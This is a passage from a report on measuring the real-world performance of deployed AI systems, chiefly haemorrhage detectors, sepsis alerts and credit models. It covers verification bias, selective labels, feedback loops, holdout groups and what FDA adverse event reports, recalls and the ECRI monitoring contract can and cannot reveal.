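Here a and c are the confirmed haemorrhages among flagged and unflagged scans, and v₁ and v₀ are the shares of each group's haemorrhages that someone confirms. In the first row of the table, 450 / 1 is 450 and 5 / 0.1 is 50, so the corrected sensitivity is 450 / 500, or 90%. This estimate is imprecise because it depends on only 5 confirmed misses. In 97% of months, between 1 and 9 of the 50 missed haemorrhages would be confirmed, which gives estimates from 98% down to 83%.

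A provider rarely knows v₀ unless it sets the rate itself. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, recommend reviewing every flagged case and a random sample of the rest. If reviewers check one unflagged case in ten, each missed case they find counts as ten.

When doctors decide whom to test, the usual correction comes from a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. It assumes that among patients with the same output, those who were tested have the disease as often as those who were not. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, apply it to 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Only 471 had angiography, the reference standard:

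| Heart scan | Patients | Had angiography | Of these, had the disease | Estimated cases in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1,423 | 427 | 195 (46%) | 650 |
| Negative | 1,265 | 44 | 5 (11%) | 144 |

Among patients who had an angiogram, the scan's sensitivity was 97.5% (195/200). The corrected sensitivity was 82% (650/794), with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 93%.

The assumption fails if doctors ordered angiography for the scan-negative patients with the worst symptoms. The disease would then be rarer among the untested patients, and the true sensitivity would be above 82%. An extension by Zhou gives a range instead of a single figure. If doctors were between half and twice as likely to test a scan-negative patient with the disease as one without it, sensitivity could be anywhere from 72% to 90%, even if testing among scan-positive patients was unbiased. Another method,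 which models how testing depends on disease, gave 71%, and which figure is right can't be determined from the hospital's records.

All these corrections become unstable when few misses are known, which is normal for a good screening tool. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients in which the corrected sensitivity rises from 77% to 87% when the number of known misses drops from two to one. They also describe a cervical cancer study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no misses, when a single miss would have reduced the figure to 70%.

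The few people who are tested may also be unusual. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) describes a prostate cancer study in which 221 men had negative results on all three screening tests. Only one of them had a biopsy, because a computer system had found a lesion on his scan. The correction for verification bias would use his result to represent the other 220. The researchers recommend giving the reference test to a random share of people with negative results.

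### Decisions that prevent the outcome

If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can see whether that person would have failed to appear in court, whereas a later test can sometimes reveal a missed disease. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this situation, in which a human decision determines which outcomes can be recorded. The cases with outcomes are not a random sample, and the judge may have used information that the software never had, such as the defendant's manner in court.

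Their method, contraction, uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants, and one releases 90 while the other releases 70. An analyst takes the lenient judge's 90, removes the 20 that the software considers riskiest, and counts how many of the remaining 70 failed to appear. The analyst can then compare this number with the failures among the strict judge's 70. The comparison is fair only if the judges get similar cases, and it shows nothing about the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge detained.

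*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail when outcomes are recorded selectively, even if the records include everything that influenced the decision. If judges always detain a certain kind of defendant, there are no released defendants of that kind to compare them with. The paper suggests using experts' decisions as labels where the experts consistently agree. This supplies the missing labels, but experts who agree may share a prejudice.

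Treatment decisions can also make the outcome impossible to observe. For example, when doctors withdraw life support from a patient they expect not to recover, no one learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' judgments of what would have happened to such patients, and scores the software on those cases separately from cases with known outcomes. Separate scores are also sensible in monitoring reports, because they let readers see how much of the result depends on opinion.

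### Rejected loan applicants

Credit scoring, a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, has the same problem, because nobody can see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications from 2012 to Lending Club, an American online lender. The company issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted. If it had lent to everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2% (if every rejected applicant had repaid) to 89% (if none had). Assumptions about similar applicants can narrow this range, but Lending Club issued no loans for the 46% of applications with credit scores below 660.

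Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, collected the missing labels by approving 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have rejected. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of these borrowers fell at least three months behind on repayments, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted in the usual way. Several of the paper's authors worked for Monedo during the research.

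The random loans also showed that testing a credit model only on accepted applicants is misleading. The model's AUROC was 0.80 on the random loans, but estimates from accepted applicants were typically wrong by 0.12. The researchers then added rejected applicants to the test, drawing their outcomes at random from the default probabilities an earlier model had assigned them. This reduced the typical error to 0.01 because the earlier probabilities were accurate enough. If a recession made those probabilities too low, the simulated outcomes would include too few defaults, and the lender would have no repayment records from rejected applicants with which to detect the error.

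Lenders have long tried to infer outcomes for rejected applicants to train better models, a practice called reject inference. Kozodoi and colleagues found that only four of nine methods for correcting the training data ranked better overall than ignoring rejected applicants. The crudest method, which assumes that every rejected applicant would have defaulted, reduced the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.67. The researchers' own method performed best, at 0.82. They conclude that reject inference has modest potential and that better evaluation is more promising.

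Another approach gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble rejected ones. If a bank accepts one in 20 applicants of a certain kind, each accepted applicant counts as 20. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) examined this approach on data from a German bank that had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications. One loan counted as 307 applications, and the weighted data were only as informative as about 342 equally weighted loans.

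Weighting by recorded characteristics also fails if the bank used information that isn't in the data. A statistical remedy exists, but it requires a characteristic that predicts repayment and played no part in the bank's decision. An earlier study that Bücker co-wrote used the number of months at the current address, but Bücker now finds that this barely predicted repayment and that none of the 13 recorded characteristics was suitable. This is to be expected, because a bank that wants to avoid defaults will base its decisions on whatever predicts them.

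Selective labels can also make a replacement model look better than the old one when it isn't. *Embryo selection with artificial intelligence* simulated an old and a new model, each with an AUROC of 0.76, and tested both only on embryos that the old model had selected. When the models' scores were weakly correlated, the old model's AUROC appeared to be 0.59 and the new one's 0.74. A bank that tests a new credit model on its existing borrowers could make the same mistake.

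Lending at random avoids these problems, but *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes that it is very costly. Kozodoi and colleagues' paper uses illustrative loans averaging $375 at 17.33% interest. On those terms, 1,967 random loans with a 66% default rate would lose about $440,000 if defaulters repaid nothing, or about $160,000 if they repaid half. A bank could lose less by randomly accepting only applicants it had narrowly rejected, but it would then learn nothing about the other rejected applicants.

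### Alerts that change the outcome

Medical alerts create a different problem, because the hospital records an outcome for every patient but the alert may have changed it. Take an invented alert that flags 200 patients a month as likely to develop septic shock, a life-threatening stage of sepsis. Without the alert, 80 of them would develop it, along with 20 patients whom the software doesn't flag. The true positive predictive value is therefore 40% and the true sensitivity is 80%. Once doctors see the alerts, they treat flagged patients early and prevent some of the cases:

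| | Flagged patients who would develop shock without the alert | Cases prevented | Apparent positive predictive value | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors can't see the alert | 80 | 0 | 40% | 80% |
| Doctors respond to the alert | 80 | 40 | 20% | 67% |
| Doctors respond faster | 80 | 60 | 10% | 50% |
| The software gets worse and doctors respond less | 60 | 20 | 20% | 50% |

In the third row, the software's accuracy is unchanged and patients do best, but its apparent performance is very poor. In the fourth row, the software misses 40 of the 100 cases, so its true sensitivity has fallen to 60%, but its apparent positive predictive value is the same as in the second row. A monitor that uses only recorded outcomes could raise an alarm when care improves and miss a real decline in the software's performance.

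Retraining on these records can cause harm. Suppose the 200 flagged patients all share a pattern of blood results, and the software flags anyone with a risk above 30%. After the alert is introduced, only 20% of patients with that pattern develop septic shock, so the retrained software gives them a risk of 20% and stops flagging them. Doctors no longer treat them early, and 40 more patients a month develop septic shock. Retraining on those cases would then bring the alert back.

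The developer can avoid this by training the software to predict what would happen without extra treatment. According to *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), the sepsis system TREWS is designed to do this. Training and monitoring such software both require data on patients whose outcomes the alert did not change.

### Hiding the output from some or all users

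**Random holdout groups.** The hospital withholds a random share of alerts and records what happens to those patients under normal care. Because chance decides who is in the group, their outcomes show the alert's true positive predictive value. Comparing them with the other flagged patients also shows whether the alert does any good. For the invented sepsis alert, which prevents half of the cases it flags, a year of this would give:

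| Share of alerts withheld | Alerts withheld | Margin of error for positive predictive value | Additional cases of septic shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48 | 14 points | 10 |
| 5% | 120 | 9 points | 24 |
| 10% | 240 | 6 points | 48 |

Doctors may also apply what they learn from the alerts they see to patients in the holdout group, which would make the alert's benefit look smaller.

The method has smaller drawbacks for the haemorrhage detector, since radiologists read every scan anyway. If the provider hid the detector's output for a random 5% of scans, radiologists would write those reports without being influenced by it. In a year, this sample would include about 300 patients with haemorrhages, enough to estimate sensitivity with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. About 270 of those patients would wait in the ordinary queue instead of moving up. Haemorrhages that the radiologists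 missed would still bias the estimate.

In **silent running**, the software processes every case but shows its output to nobody, as in Kelly and colleagues' breast-screening study in London. It is most useful before launch or at a new hospital. Once alerts go live, the system affects the outcomes, even if a new version runs silently beside the old one, because the old version's alerts still change what happens to patients.

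In a **staggered introduction**, hospitals switch on the alert one at a time in random order, for example three months apart. Those still waiting provide outcomes that the alert has not affected and show whether sepsis rates are changing everywhere, for instance because of winter infections. The comparison ends when the last hospital starts, so it can't detect a decline two years later. It also needs many hospitals, because differences between a few of them could look like effects of the alert.

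### Adjusting the data instead

A hospital that doesn't want to withhold alerts can monitor only the patients whom doctors chose not to treat. Feng and colleagues show that this can reveal changes in calibration or predictive value under either of two assumptions:

- *Treatment depends only on recorded information.* Among patients with the same predicted risk and the same recorded characteristics, doctors' decisions are unrelated to what would have happened without treatment.
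- *The selection stays constant.* Doctors may use unrecorded information, but the resulting bias doesn't change over time. For example, if untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% always have a true risk 10 points lower than all patients with that prediction, a rise in septic shock among the untreated still reflects a real change.

The second assumption is likely to fail as doctors' trust in the software changes. High trust also leaves few untreated patients to monitor. If doctors treat 90% of the 200 patients flagged each month, 20 remain untreated, and estimating the positive predictive value to within 10 points takes about five months. If they treat 99%, it takes almost four years.

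Feng and colleagues applied their method to a tool that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the monitor raised an alarm about the version that was not retrained, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated.

The hospital can also give more weight to untreated patients who resemble treated ones, as banks do with accepted applicants. This works only if every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated and the hospital estimates that chance correctly. The better the software, the less likely the first condition is to hold, because doctors will treat nearly everyone it flags.

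In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023), Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues from the University of California, San Francisco, and the FDA compared several such methods in simulations. The simulated software predicts unplanned returns to hospital, and doctors can respond to a prediction by booking a follow-up appointment. In each of 12 scenarios, patients' risks changed suddenly after the 500th patient. A monitor that ignored the effect of the appointments was the fastest to detect some changes and among the slowest to detect others.

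Randomly assigning appointments helped detect the change only when it affected the risks of patients with appointments. Randomisation slowed detection when the change affected patients without appointments, because most patients already had none under ordinary care. Among the methods that allowed for the effect of appointments, the most powerful searched for groups of patients whose predicted risks were too extreme. It did about as well with ordinary data as with randomised data. With ordinary data, however, it assumes that treatment depends only on recorded information, and the simulations did not test what happens when that assumption is false.

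### Whether it is ethical to withhold an alert

The objection to a holdout group is that the hospital has information suggesting a patient may be in danger and deliberately doesn't tell the doctor. In the sepsis example, withholding 10% of alerts to measure a product that already works causes 48 additional cases of septic shock a year. The objection is especially strong for a system like TREWS, which Feng and colleagues say has been shown to reduce deaths in hospital.

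The case for withholding some alerts is that it may be unclear whether the current version helps current patients. Alerts can also do harm by prompting unnecessary antibiotics, which have side effects and encourage resistance, and by taking doctors away from other patients for false alarms. If an alert has stopped working, every patient is exposed to those harms, and without a comparison group the hospital might not find out for years.

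The disagreement therefore depends largely on how good the existing evidence is. A small holdout is easiest to justify when the alert's benefit is uncertain, as it is when a hospital first introduces the alert or after a major change in the software or in treatment. An ethics committee should approve the holdout and set a rule for stopping it early. A permanent holdout is much harder to defend once a trial has shown that the alert saves lives. The hospital should then monitor untreated patients and have specialists review a random sample of records, although the results will be less certain.

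In lending, randomisation means giving loans to people the bank expects to default. Some would repay and benefit from the loan, but others would end up with debts they can't afford. A bank that does this should keep the loans small and limit what it can recover from borrowers who default.

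## What complaints, incident reports and recalls reveal

Hospitals and manufacturers already have some evidence that doesn't require withholding alerts or adding labels, because people sometimes complain or file a report when they see something go wrong. Some of these reports describe failures that no audit would have looked for. But several people must act before a report reaches the regulator, and a missed diagnosis can be lost at any step.

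### How a missed haemorrhage becomes a report

One patient in the running example arrives with a headache after a fall. The detector doesn't flag his scan, so it waits four hours in the ordinary queue. By the time a radiologist finds the haemorrhage, he has lost consciousness.

Someone has to notice the software's error to report it. A radiologist who sees the haemorrhage has little reason to notice that the software didn't flag it, since 86% of scans have no flag. If the radiologist misses the haemorrhage too, the hospital may learn of it only when the patient comes back.

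Someone then has to connect the harm with the software. Haemorrhages can get worse on their own, and a short-staffed night shift could also explain the delay. To attribute the harm to the detector, a doctor or safety officer must look up its output and judge whether a flag would have led to treatment early enough to prevent the harm.

The next step is to file a report. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists three reasons people under-report problems with medical devices: they don't connect the event with the device, they don't know how to report it, or they work in places where reporting is unusual. A US hospital must report a serious injury, but it would not have to report the miss if the man had come to no harm. Staff may also doubt that a single wrong answer counts as a malfunction, since even a detector that performs as declared misses one haemorrhage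 in ten.

Finally, the report has to name the right product and the right kind of problem, or nobody searching for the detector's errors will find it. With invented but plausible shares at each step, a year of the running example might look like this:

| Step | Share that gets through | Cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses a haemorrhage | | 600 |
| The miss comes to light | 1 in 10 | 60 |
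| Staff connect it with the detector | 1 in 2 | 30 |
| Someone files a report | 2 in 5 | 12 |
| The report names the product and problem correctly | 1 in 2 | 6 |

If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, the detector would miss 1,200 haemorrhages a year and the number of usable reports would rise from 6 to 12. A news story that made staff twice as likely to report misses would also raise the number of reports to 12, even if sensitivity stayed at 90%.

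One report to the FDA described a missed diagnosis. In January 2019, a patient had a negative result from HeartFlow, a product that assesses blood flow in the heart's arteries. The patient later had serious chest pain, and a further scan led doctors to conclude that the first result was a false negative. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) traced the report in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. The manufacturer had filed it as an injury and, after investigating, blamed a human analyst's mistake rather than the software. Without the chest pain and the second scan, the missed diagnosis would probably not have been reported.

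### Crashes and wrong answers

When software crashes, users see that it has stopped and know which product to blame. A wrong answer usually looks just like a right one, so a given crash is more likely to lead to a report than a given missed haemorrhage.

Reports of wrong results outnumbered reports of alarm or software problems in recent data from openFDA, the FDA's public data service. From June to October 2026, the most common problem code for all devices was "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings", with 250,506 entries. Alarm systems had 32,720 and computer software problems had 10,231.

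The likely explanation is that some wrong answers are easy to check. People who doubt a glucose reading can repeat the test within minutes or compare the number with how they feel. A laboratory that doubts the identity of a microbe can test the sample again. When software does not flag a head scan, the radiologist still reads the scan but has no reason to compare that reading with the software's result.

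### AI devices in the FDA's database

The FDA stores adverse event reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Babic and colleagues compiled a dataset of 823 AI devices cleared from 2010 to 2023 and 943 reports. Of these reports, 857 described malfunctions, 84 described injuries and two described deaths. Both deaths involved users of a blood glucose monitor, and in both cases nothing in the family's account suggested that the monitor was responsible.

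A system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 of the reports and the glucose monitor for 275, together 63% of the total. The four product types with the most reports accounted for 82%. (The paper's text gives a figure of over 98% for fewer than five devices, which is inconsistent with its own table.) Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are worse than others, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

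Most AI devices have no reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports for 36 of 691 devices. Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026) gives a more recent count of at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025. The totals differ partly because researchers used different periods and lists of devices. The FDA has no code that marks a product as AI, so researchers have to match reports to a separate list.

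Many reports also lack basic facts, and those about AI devices lack them more often than others:

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

When reports omit the location, nobody can tell whether five reports of missed haemorrhages came from five hospitals or from one hospital with a new scanner. Manufacturers can't always get the missing details. In one report about the glucose monitor, the company wrote that the user had refused to help it investigate.

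### What recalls add

A recall in the United States means that a company removes or corrects a product that breaks the FDA's rules, often only by repairing its software. Lee, Kramer and colleagues found in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled by November 2024. Those 60 devices had 182 recalls in total, of which 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 involved delays or loss of function.

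Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. The study's survival analysis, which corrects for many AI devices being new and having had little time for later recalls, also shows the risk falling with age. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall within a year, another 3.1% in the next two years and 1.7% in the two years after that. Many of the faults were therefore probably present at launch. Slow drift, if detected, would tend to cause later recalls.

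*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examines the causes that companies gave for 162 recalls. Software design accounted for 42%, compared with 7% of recalls for all 510(k) devices, and companies were still investigating the cause of another 23%. None of the 42 causes in the FDA's scheme refers to training data, drift or falling accuracy. A company that recalled the haemorrhage detector because its sensitivity had dropped would probably choose "software design", the same category as for a display error.

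Recalls also show how much MAUDE misses, so an absence of reports is poor evidence that a device is working well. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. They searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries, and found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43. Some reports may exist under a misspelled or incomplete product name, and some companies may have found the fault in their own tests.

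### Recalls and testing before sale

Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for company type, clearance year and medical specialty. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one.

The link was much less certain once Ren and colleagues allowed for other differences. For a typical radiology product that combines software with hardware and has no reported problems, their model predicts a first-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The 95% intervals are 1.6% to 16.8% and 1.2% to 12.7%, so the data are compatible with no difference. Hardware matters more, since companies had recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of standalone software.

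Clinical testing plausibly catches faults before sale, but these studies can't prove it. So many devices also lack clinical evidence that its absence doesn't identify those most likely to fail. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices authorised by December 2025 to a registered prospective trial.

### The TruDi reports and the question of cause

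In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation of TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. TruDi had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added AI to the system. According to Aaj TV's *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026), which carried the story, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events after it. At least 10 patients were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

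Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes lawsuits in which two patients who had strokes allege that the AI contributed to their injuries. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during the operations, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury.

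Integra is right that a single report can't prove the navigation system caused an injury. Sinus surgery takes place close to the brain and major arteries, and surgeons injured patients before navigation systems existed. The rise in reports, to roughly nine times as many a year, is harder to dismiss. But MAUDE doesn't record how many operations surgeons performed with each version. If they used the new version nine times as often, the rate per operation would be the same. Publicity and lawsuits may also have prompted people to report events they would once have ignored.

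The FDA could settle much of this by asking the company for the number of operations by software version, and for records that compare where the system showed the surgeon's instrument with where it was. The reports give the FDA a good reason to ask, and it could order a study under section 522 if the answers were inadequate.

### Why report counts are not error rates

The number of reports about missed haemorrhages depends on three quantities:

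reports = haemorrhages scanned × share missed × share of misses reported.

MAUDE provides only the number of reports. Three invented products show how little that reveals about accuracy:

| Product | Haemorrhages scanned a year | Share missed | Share of misses reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 10% | 1% | 6 |
| B | 6,000 | 20% | 0.5% | 6 |
| C | 60,000 | 5% | 0.2% | 6 |

Product B misses four times as large a share of haemorrhages as product C, but a regulator would see six reports for each.

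Software makers could easily supply part of the missing information, because their products can count every scan they process. Dividing confirmed reports by that count would give a minimum error rate. The true rate could still be 100 times higher, as it is for product A.

Some failures can't appear in individual reports. Babic and colleagues imagine software that estimates an 80% chance that each of 100 patients has a disease, when only 30 of them have it. The software is badly calibrated, but no single patient's result shows it.

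### What reports are good for

Reports are most useful for rare, severe failures. Suppose the haemorrhage detector attaches one result in 100,000 to the wrong patient. An audit of 2,780 random scans, enough to estimate sensitivity to within 5 percentage points, would have less than a 3% chance of including such a case. The detector's customers process 120,000 scans a year, so they would encounter about one such error a year, and one well-described report could reveal the fault.

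Reports can also reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. Babic and colleagues found only two reports for the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely. In both cases, the system failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Nobody was seriously hurt, but the same failure could kill a patient, and a study of how accurately the software reads heart rhythms would not have detected it. In another report, a user of the glucose monitor got a false result from an expired test-strip cartridge. The remedy there is probably a change to the packaging or instructions, since retraining the model would not prevent the error.

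*Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* reaches a similar conclusion about the database as a whole. Under-reporting makes it unsuitable for measuring how common an event is, but it can indicate what kinds of risk patients face. Someone therefore has to read the written descriptions, which are more useful than the totals.

### Attempts to improve reporting

In August 2026, ECRI, a nonprofit that works on patient safety, extended its Problem Reporting Network to AI (ECRI, 2026). The network will collect reports of errors in patient care and investigate them (Pennic, 2026). Healthcare organisations can also use it to report AI-related risks (Taylor, 2026), which suggests that they need not wait until someone is hurt. ECRI plans to work with the FDA on tracking AI devices in hospitals (Health Data Management, 2026).

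Independent investigators could help most by working out what caused an error, because they can ask a hospital for the software's output and the patient's record. They could also notice similar cases at different hospitals. But they would still depend on someone at a hospital noticing the error.

Better codes would make reports easier to find. Regulators in several countries share a coding scheme with 27 broad categories of device problem. A missed haemorrhage could reasonably go under "output", "computer software" or "usage", so a search of one category would miss reports in the others. The American Hospital Association has urged the FDA to adapt its adverse event reporting to AI, according to RAPS. A useful form for AI errors would record:

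- whether the software missed a finding, raised a false flag or gave a correct result for the wrong patient
- the software version and the hospital
- whether the user saw the output and followed it
- how the user discovered the error.

The last item would help analysts judge which errors usually stay hidden. For example, if every reported miss was discovered because the patient returned, the data would not include misses in patients who went elsewhere or died at home.

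Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers, besides reporting individual events, tell the FDA every quarter about significant changes in training data or in how and where customers use the device, and check whether similar patients get similar results. This could expose problems that no single case reveals, although Babic and colleagues concede that conditions may change without the manufacturer's knowledge. They also suggest an independent investigation of deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report. That would improve the classification of events but delay urgent warnings. It would be safer to file at once and correct the report later, as the EU AI Act allows.

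### What incident reporting under the EU AI Act can add

The Act's reporting duties don't bind anyone in practice yet, so there are no incident reports to study. Once they do, deployers that identify a serious incident will have to inform the provider immediately. A provider with no outcome data of its own could then learn of a death from a hospital that uses its software. But the hospital must first connect the death with the software, and a reporting deadline doesn't help it do that.

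The Act will add little for the haemorrhage detector, because it will only require makers of medical devices to report breaches of fundamental-rights law. If the detector missed 20% of haemorrhages in one ethnic group and 10% in the others, each miss would look like an ordinary error, and only labeled cases from each group could reveal the difference.

The same difficulty affects recruitment and credit scoring, because a rejected applicant doesn't know how the software treated similar people. Reporting will work better when the harm is obvious without labels, as when a control system shuts down part of an electricity grid.

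An incident report can still lead to better evidence, because the provider must investigate. Suppose a patient dies after the detector misses a haemorrhage at a hospital that scans 500 heads a month. The provider could have specialists re-read the last three months of scans, which would include about 75 haemorrhages, and estimate the detector's sensitivity there to within about 7 percentage points. Examining only the scan of the patient who died would show why the detector missed that haemorrhage, but not how many others it had missed.

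## What providers and hospitals do now

Companies and hospitals publish little about how they monitor AI systems in routine use. Most of the available evidence concerns what manufacturers' documents mention or what organisations plan to do, which may differ from what they do.

### The 9% figure

Dolin and colleagues write that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools include a post-deployment surveillance plan. They take the figure from a review of reporting gaps that Muralidharan and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2024, but they don't give the number of devices or explain what counted as a plan.

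The figure predates the FDA's draft guidance recommending monitoring plans, which came out in January 2025, three months after the review. The agency has authorised hundreds more AI devices since then.

Studies of reporting gaps usually rely on the summaries that the FDA publishes, which may not show whether a company monitors its device. More than 96% of AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, according to the American Hospital Association. The eCFR's *§ 807.92 Content and format of a 510(k) summary* requires the summary to explain the basis for finding the device substantially equivalent to an older one. The FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for a 510(k), so a company could have specialists re-read 500 scans a month without mentioning it in the summary, or describe a plan there and not carry it out.

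All manufacturers must at least handle complaints and gather feedback, so the 9% figure doesn't mean that the other 91% of products go unmonitored. But without public plans, a hospital choosing between two haemorrhage detectors may be unable to find out which company checks its detector's accuracy after sale.

Public summaries also usually omit safety risks. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found them reported for only 6.1% of devices cleared up to July 2023. Journals had published results for 39.4% of the devices, so evidence sometimes exists outside the FDA's documents.

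A newer study, *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026), screened 1,105 FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025 and checked 519 of them against six principles of trustworthy AI. Of the 519, 57.6% had evidence on robustness, but only 8.3% (about 43) had evidence on traceability, which broadly means keeping records of how a system was built and how it behaves. The 8.3% is close to the 9% figure, but the two studies counted different things, and neither counted how many companies monitor their products.

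### What hospitals check

The American Hospital Association told the FDA in a letter that hospitals "continually assess the strengths and limitations" of their AI models. It also said that rural and safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor or uninsured patients, may lack the staff for ongoing measurement, and that many of them have not deployed AI tools as a result. The association gave no figures for how many hospitals test these tools for accuracy or bias on their own patients.

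Dolin and colleagues describe clinicians calculating an AI system's average performance by hand, at irregular intervals. They warn that patients may already have been harmed by the time anyone notices a decline.

A small hospital would struggle to do better alone, as the running example shows. Estimating sensitivity to within 5 percentage points takes about 2,780 randomly chosen scans. A hospital that scans 500 heads a month would need more than five months of scans and 139 hours of a specialist's time to label them. If 20 such hospitals shared the work, each would label 139 scans in about seven hours.

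AMIA's *Washington Download* (2025) reports that the association, which represents medical informatics specialists, supports sharing data between institutions to produce combined reports. This would make monitoring affordable for more hospitals, but a combined figure can hide a local failure. If sensitivity fell to 50% at one of the 20 hospitals and stayed at 90% at the others, the overall figure would fall only to 88%. That hospital would have contributed only about seven haemorrhages to the sample, too few to estimate its own sensitivity precisely.

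Some hospitals may rely on clinicians to catch the software's errors. Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, questioned this at a conference in November 2026. His example, reported by Health Data Management, was a clinician who has to look at every X-ray but only glances at it. A hospital can't learn from this requirement alone how often clinicians catch serious mistakes. It could find out by having specialists re-read a random sample of the X-rays and comparing their findings with both the software's output and the clinician's report.

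Schabacker also wants hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to act when something goes wrong. For the haemorrhage detector, a radiologist might be allowed to ignore a flag but not to switch off the software for the whole department. Someone also has to decide when the software is safe to switch back on. Without such rules, a hospital could discover a fall in sensitivity and keep using the detector while staff worked out whose decision it was.

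### Published measurements in medicine and lending

Some organisations have measured performance in the field, as in the studies of haemorrhage detectors at 37 US radiology practices and 44 UK hospitals. These studies show that large-scale measurement is possible, but each covers a limited period and can't show whether the sites kept checking afterwards.

Such measurements are especially valuable in radiology, where few products have been tested in a prospective trial. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, more than three-quarters of cleared AI devices are for radiology, but registered trials cover only 0.3% of radiology tools.

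Outside medicine, banks commonly check for drift with the population stability index. The lender Monedo went beyond drift checks by using its random loans in Spain to find out whether applicants it would normally reject would repay. Monedo needed no other organisation's help because it chose the borrowers and held their repayment records. The maker of the haemorrhage detector would need hospitals to supply the equivalent records.

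### The FDA's contract with ECRI

On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI-enabled medical devices perform in real use. Schabacker had mentioned the contract two weeks earlier, when he said ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help build the system. He didn't give the contract's value or a timetable.

ECRI will set up a Clinical AI Advisory Group of hospitals, which will provide 12 months of operating data, according to *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026), a Taiwanese news report based on coverage in an American trade magazine. ECRI will also test selected devices in its own laboratory and build a public website with performance dashboards, so that regulators, manufacturers and hospitals can spot problems early.

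Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, writes that ECRI will recruit hospitals through March 2027 and publish evaluation reports. Yesil, a physician who writes about health AI, doesn't name a source for the date. If the date is right and the year of data collection starts when recruitment ends, the full data won't be available until spring 2028.

Neither account says who will determine whether each device's output was correct. Without labels, the project could still answer several useful questions about a product like the haemorrhage detector:

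| Question | Can data without labels answer it? |
|---|---|
| How often does the software fail to return a result? | Yes, if the logs record failures |
| Do radiologists open flagged scans sooner than others? | Yes, from recorded times |
| Did the flag rate change after a software update? | Yes, but not whether accuracy changed |
| Does one hospital get more flags than another? | Yes, but not whether the extra flags are correct |
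| What share of haemorrhages does the software miss? | No |
| Does it miss more haemorrhages in one group of patients? | No |

A dashboard that shows only flag rates could mislead its users, because a high rate might be due to a faulty scanner or to more patients having haemorrhages.

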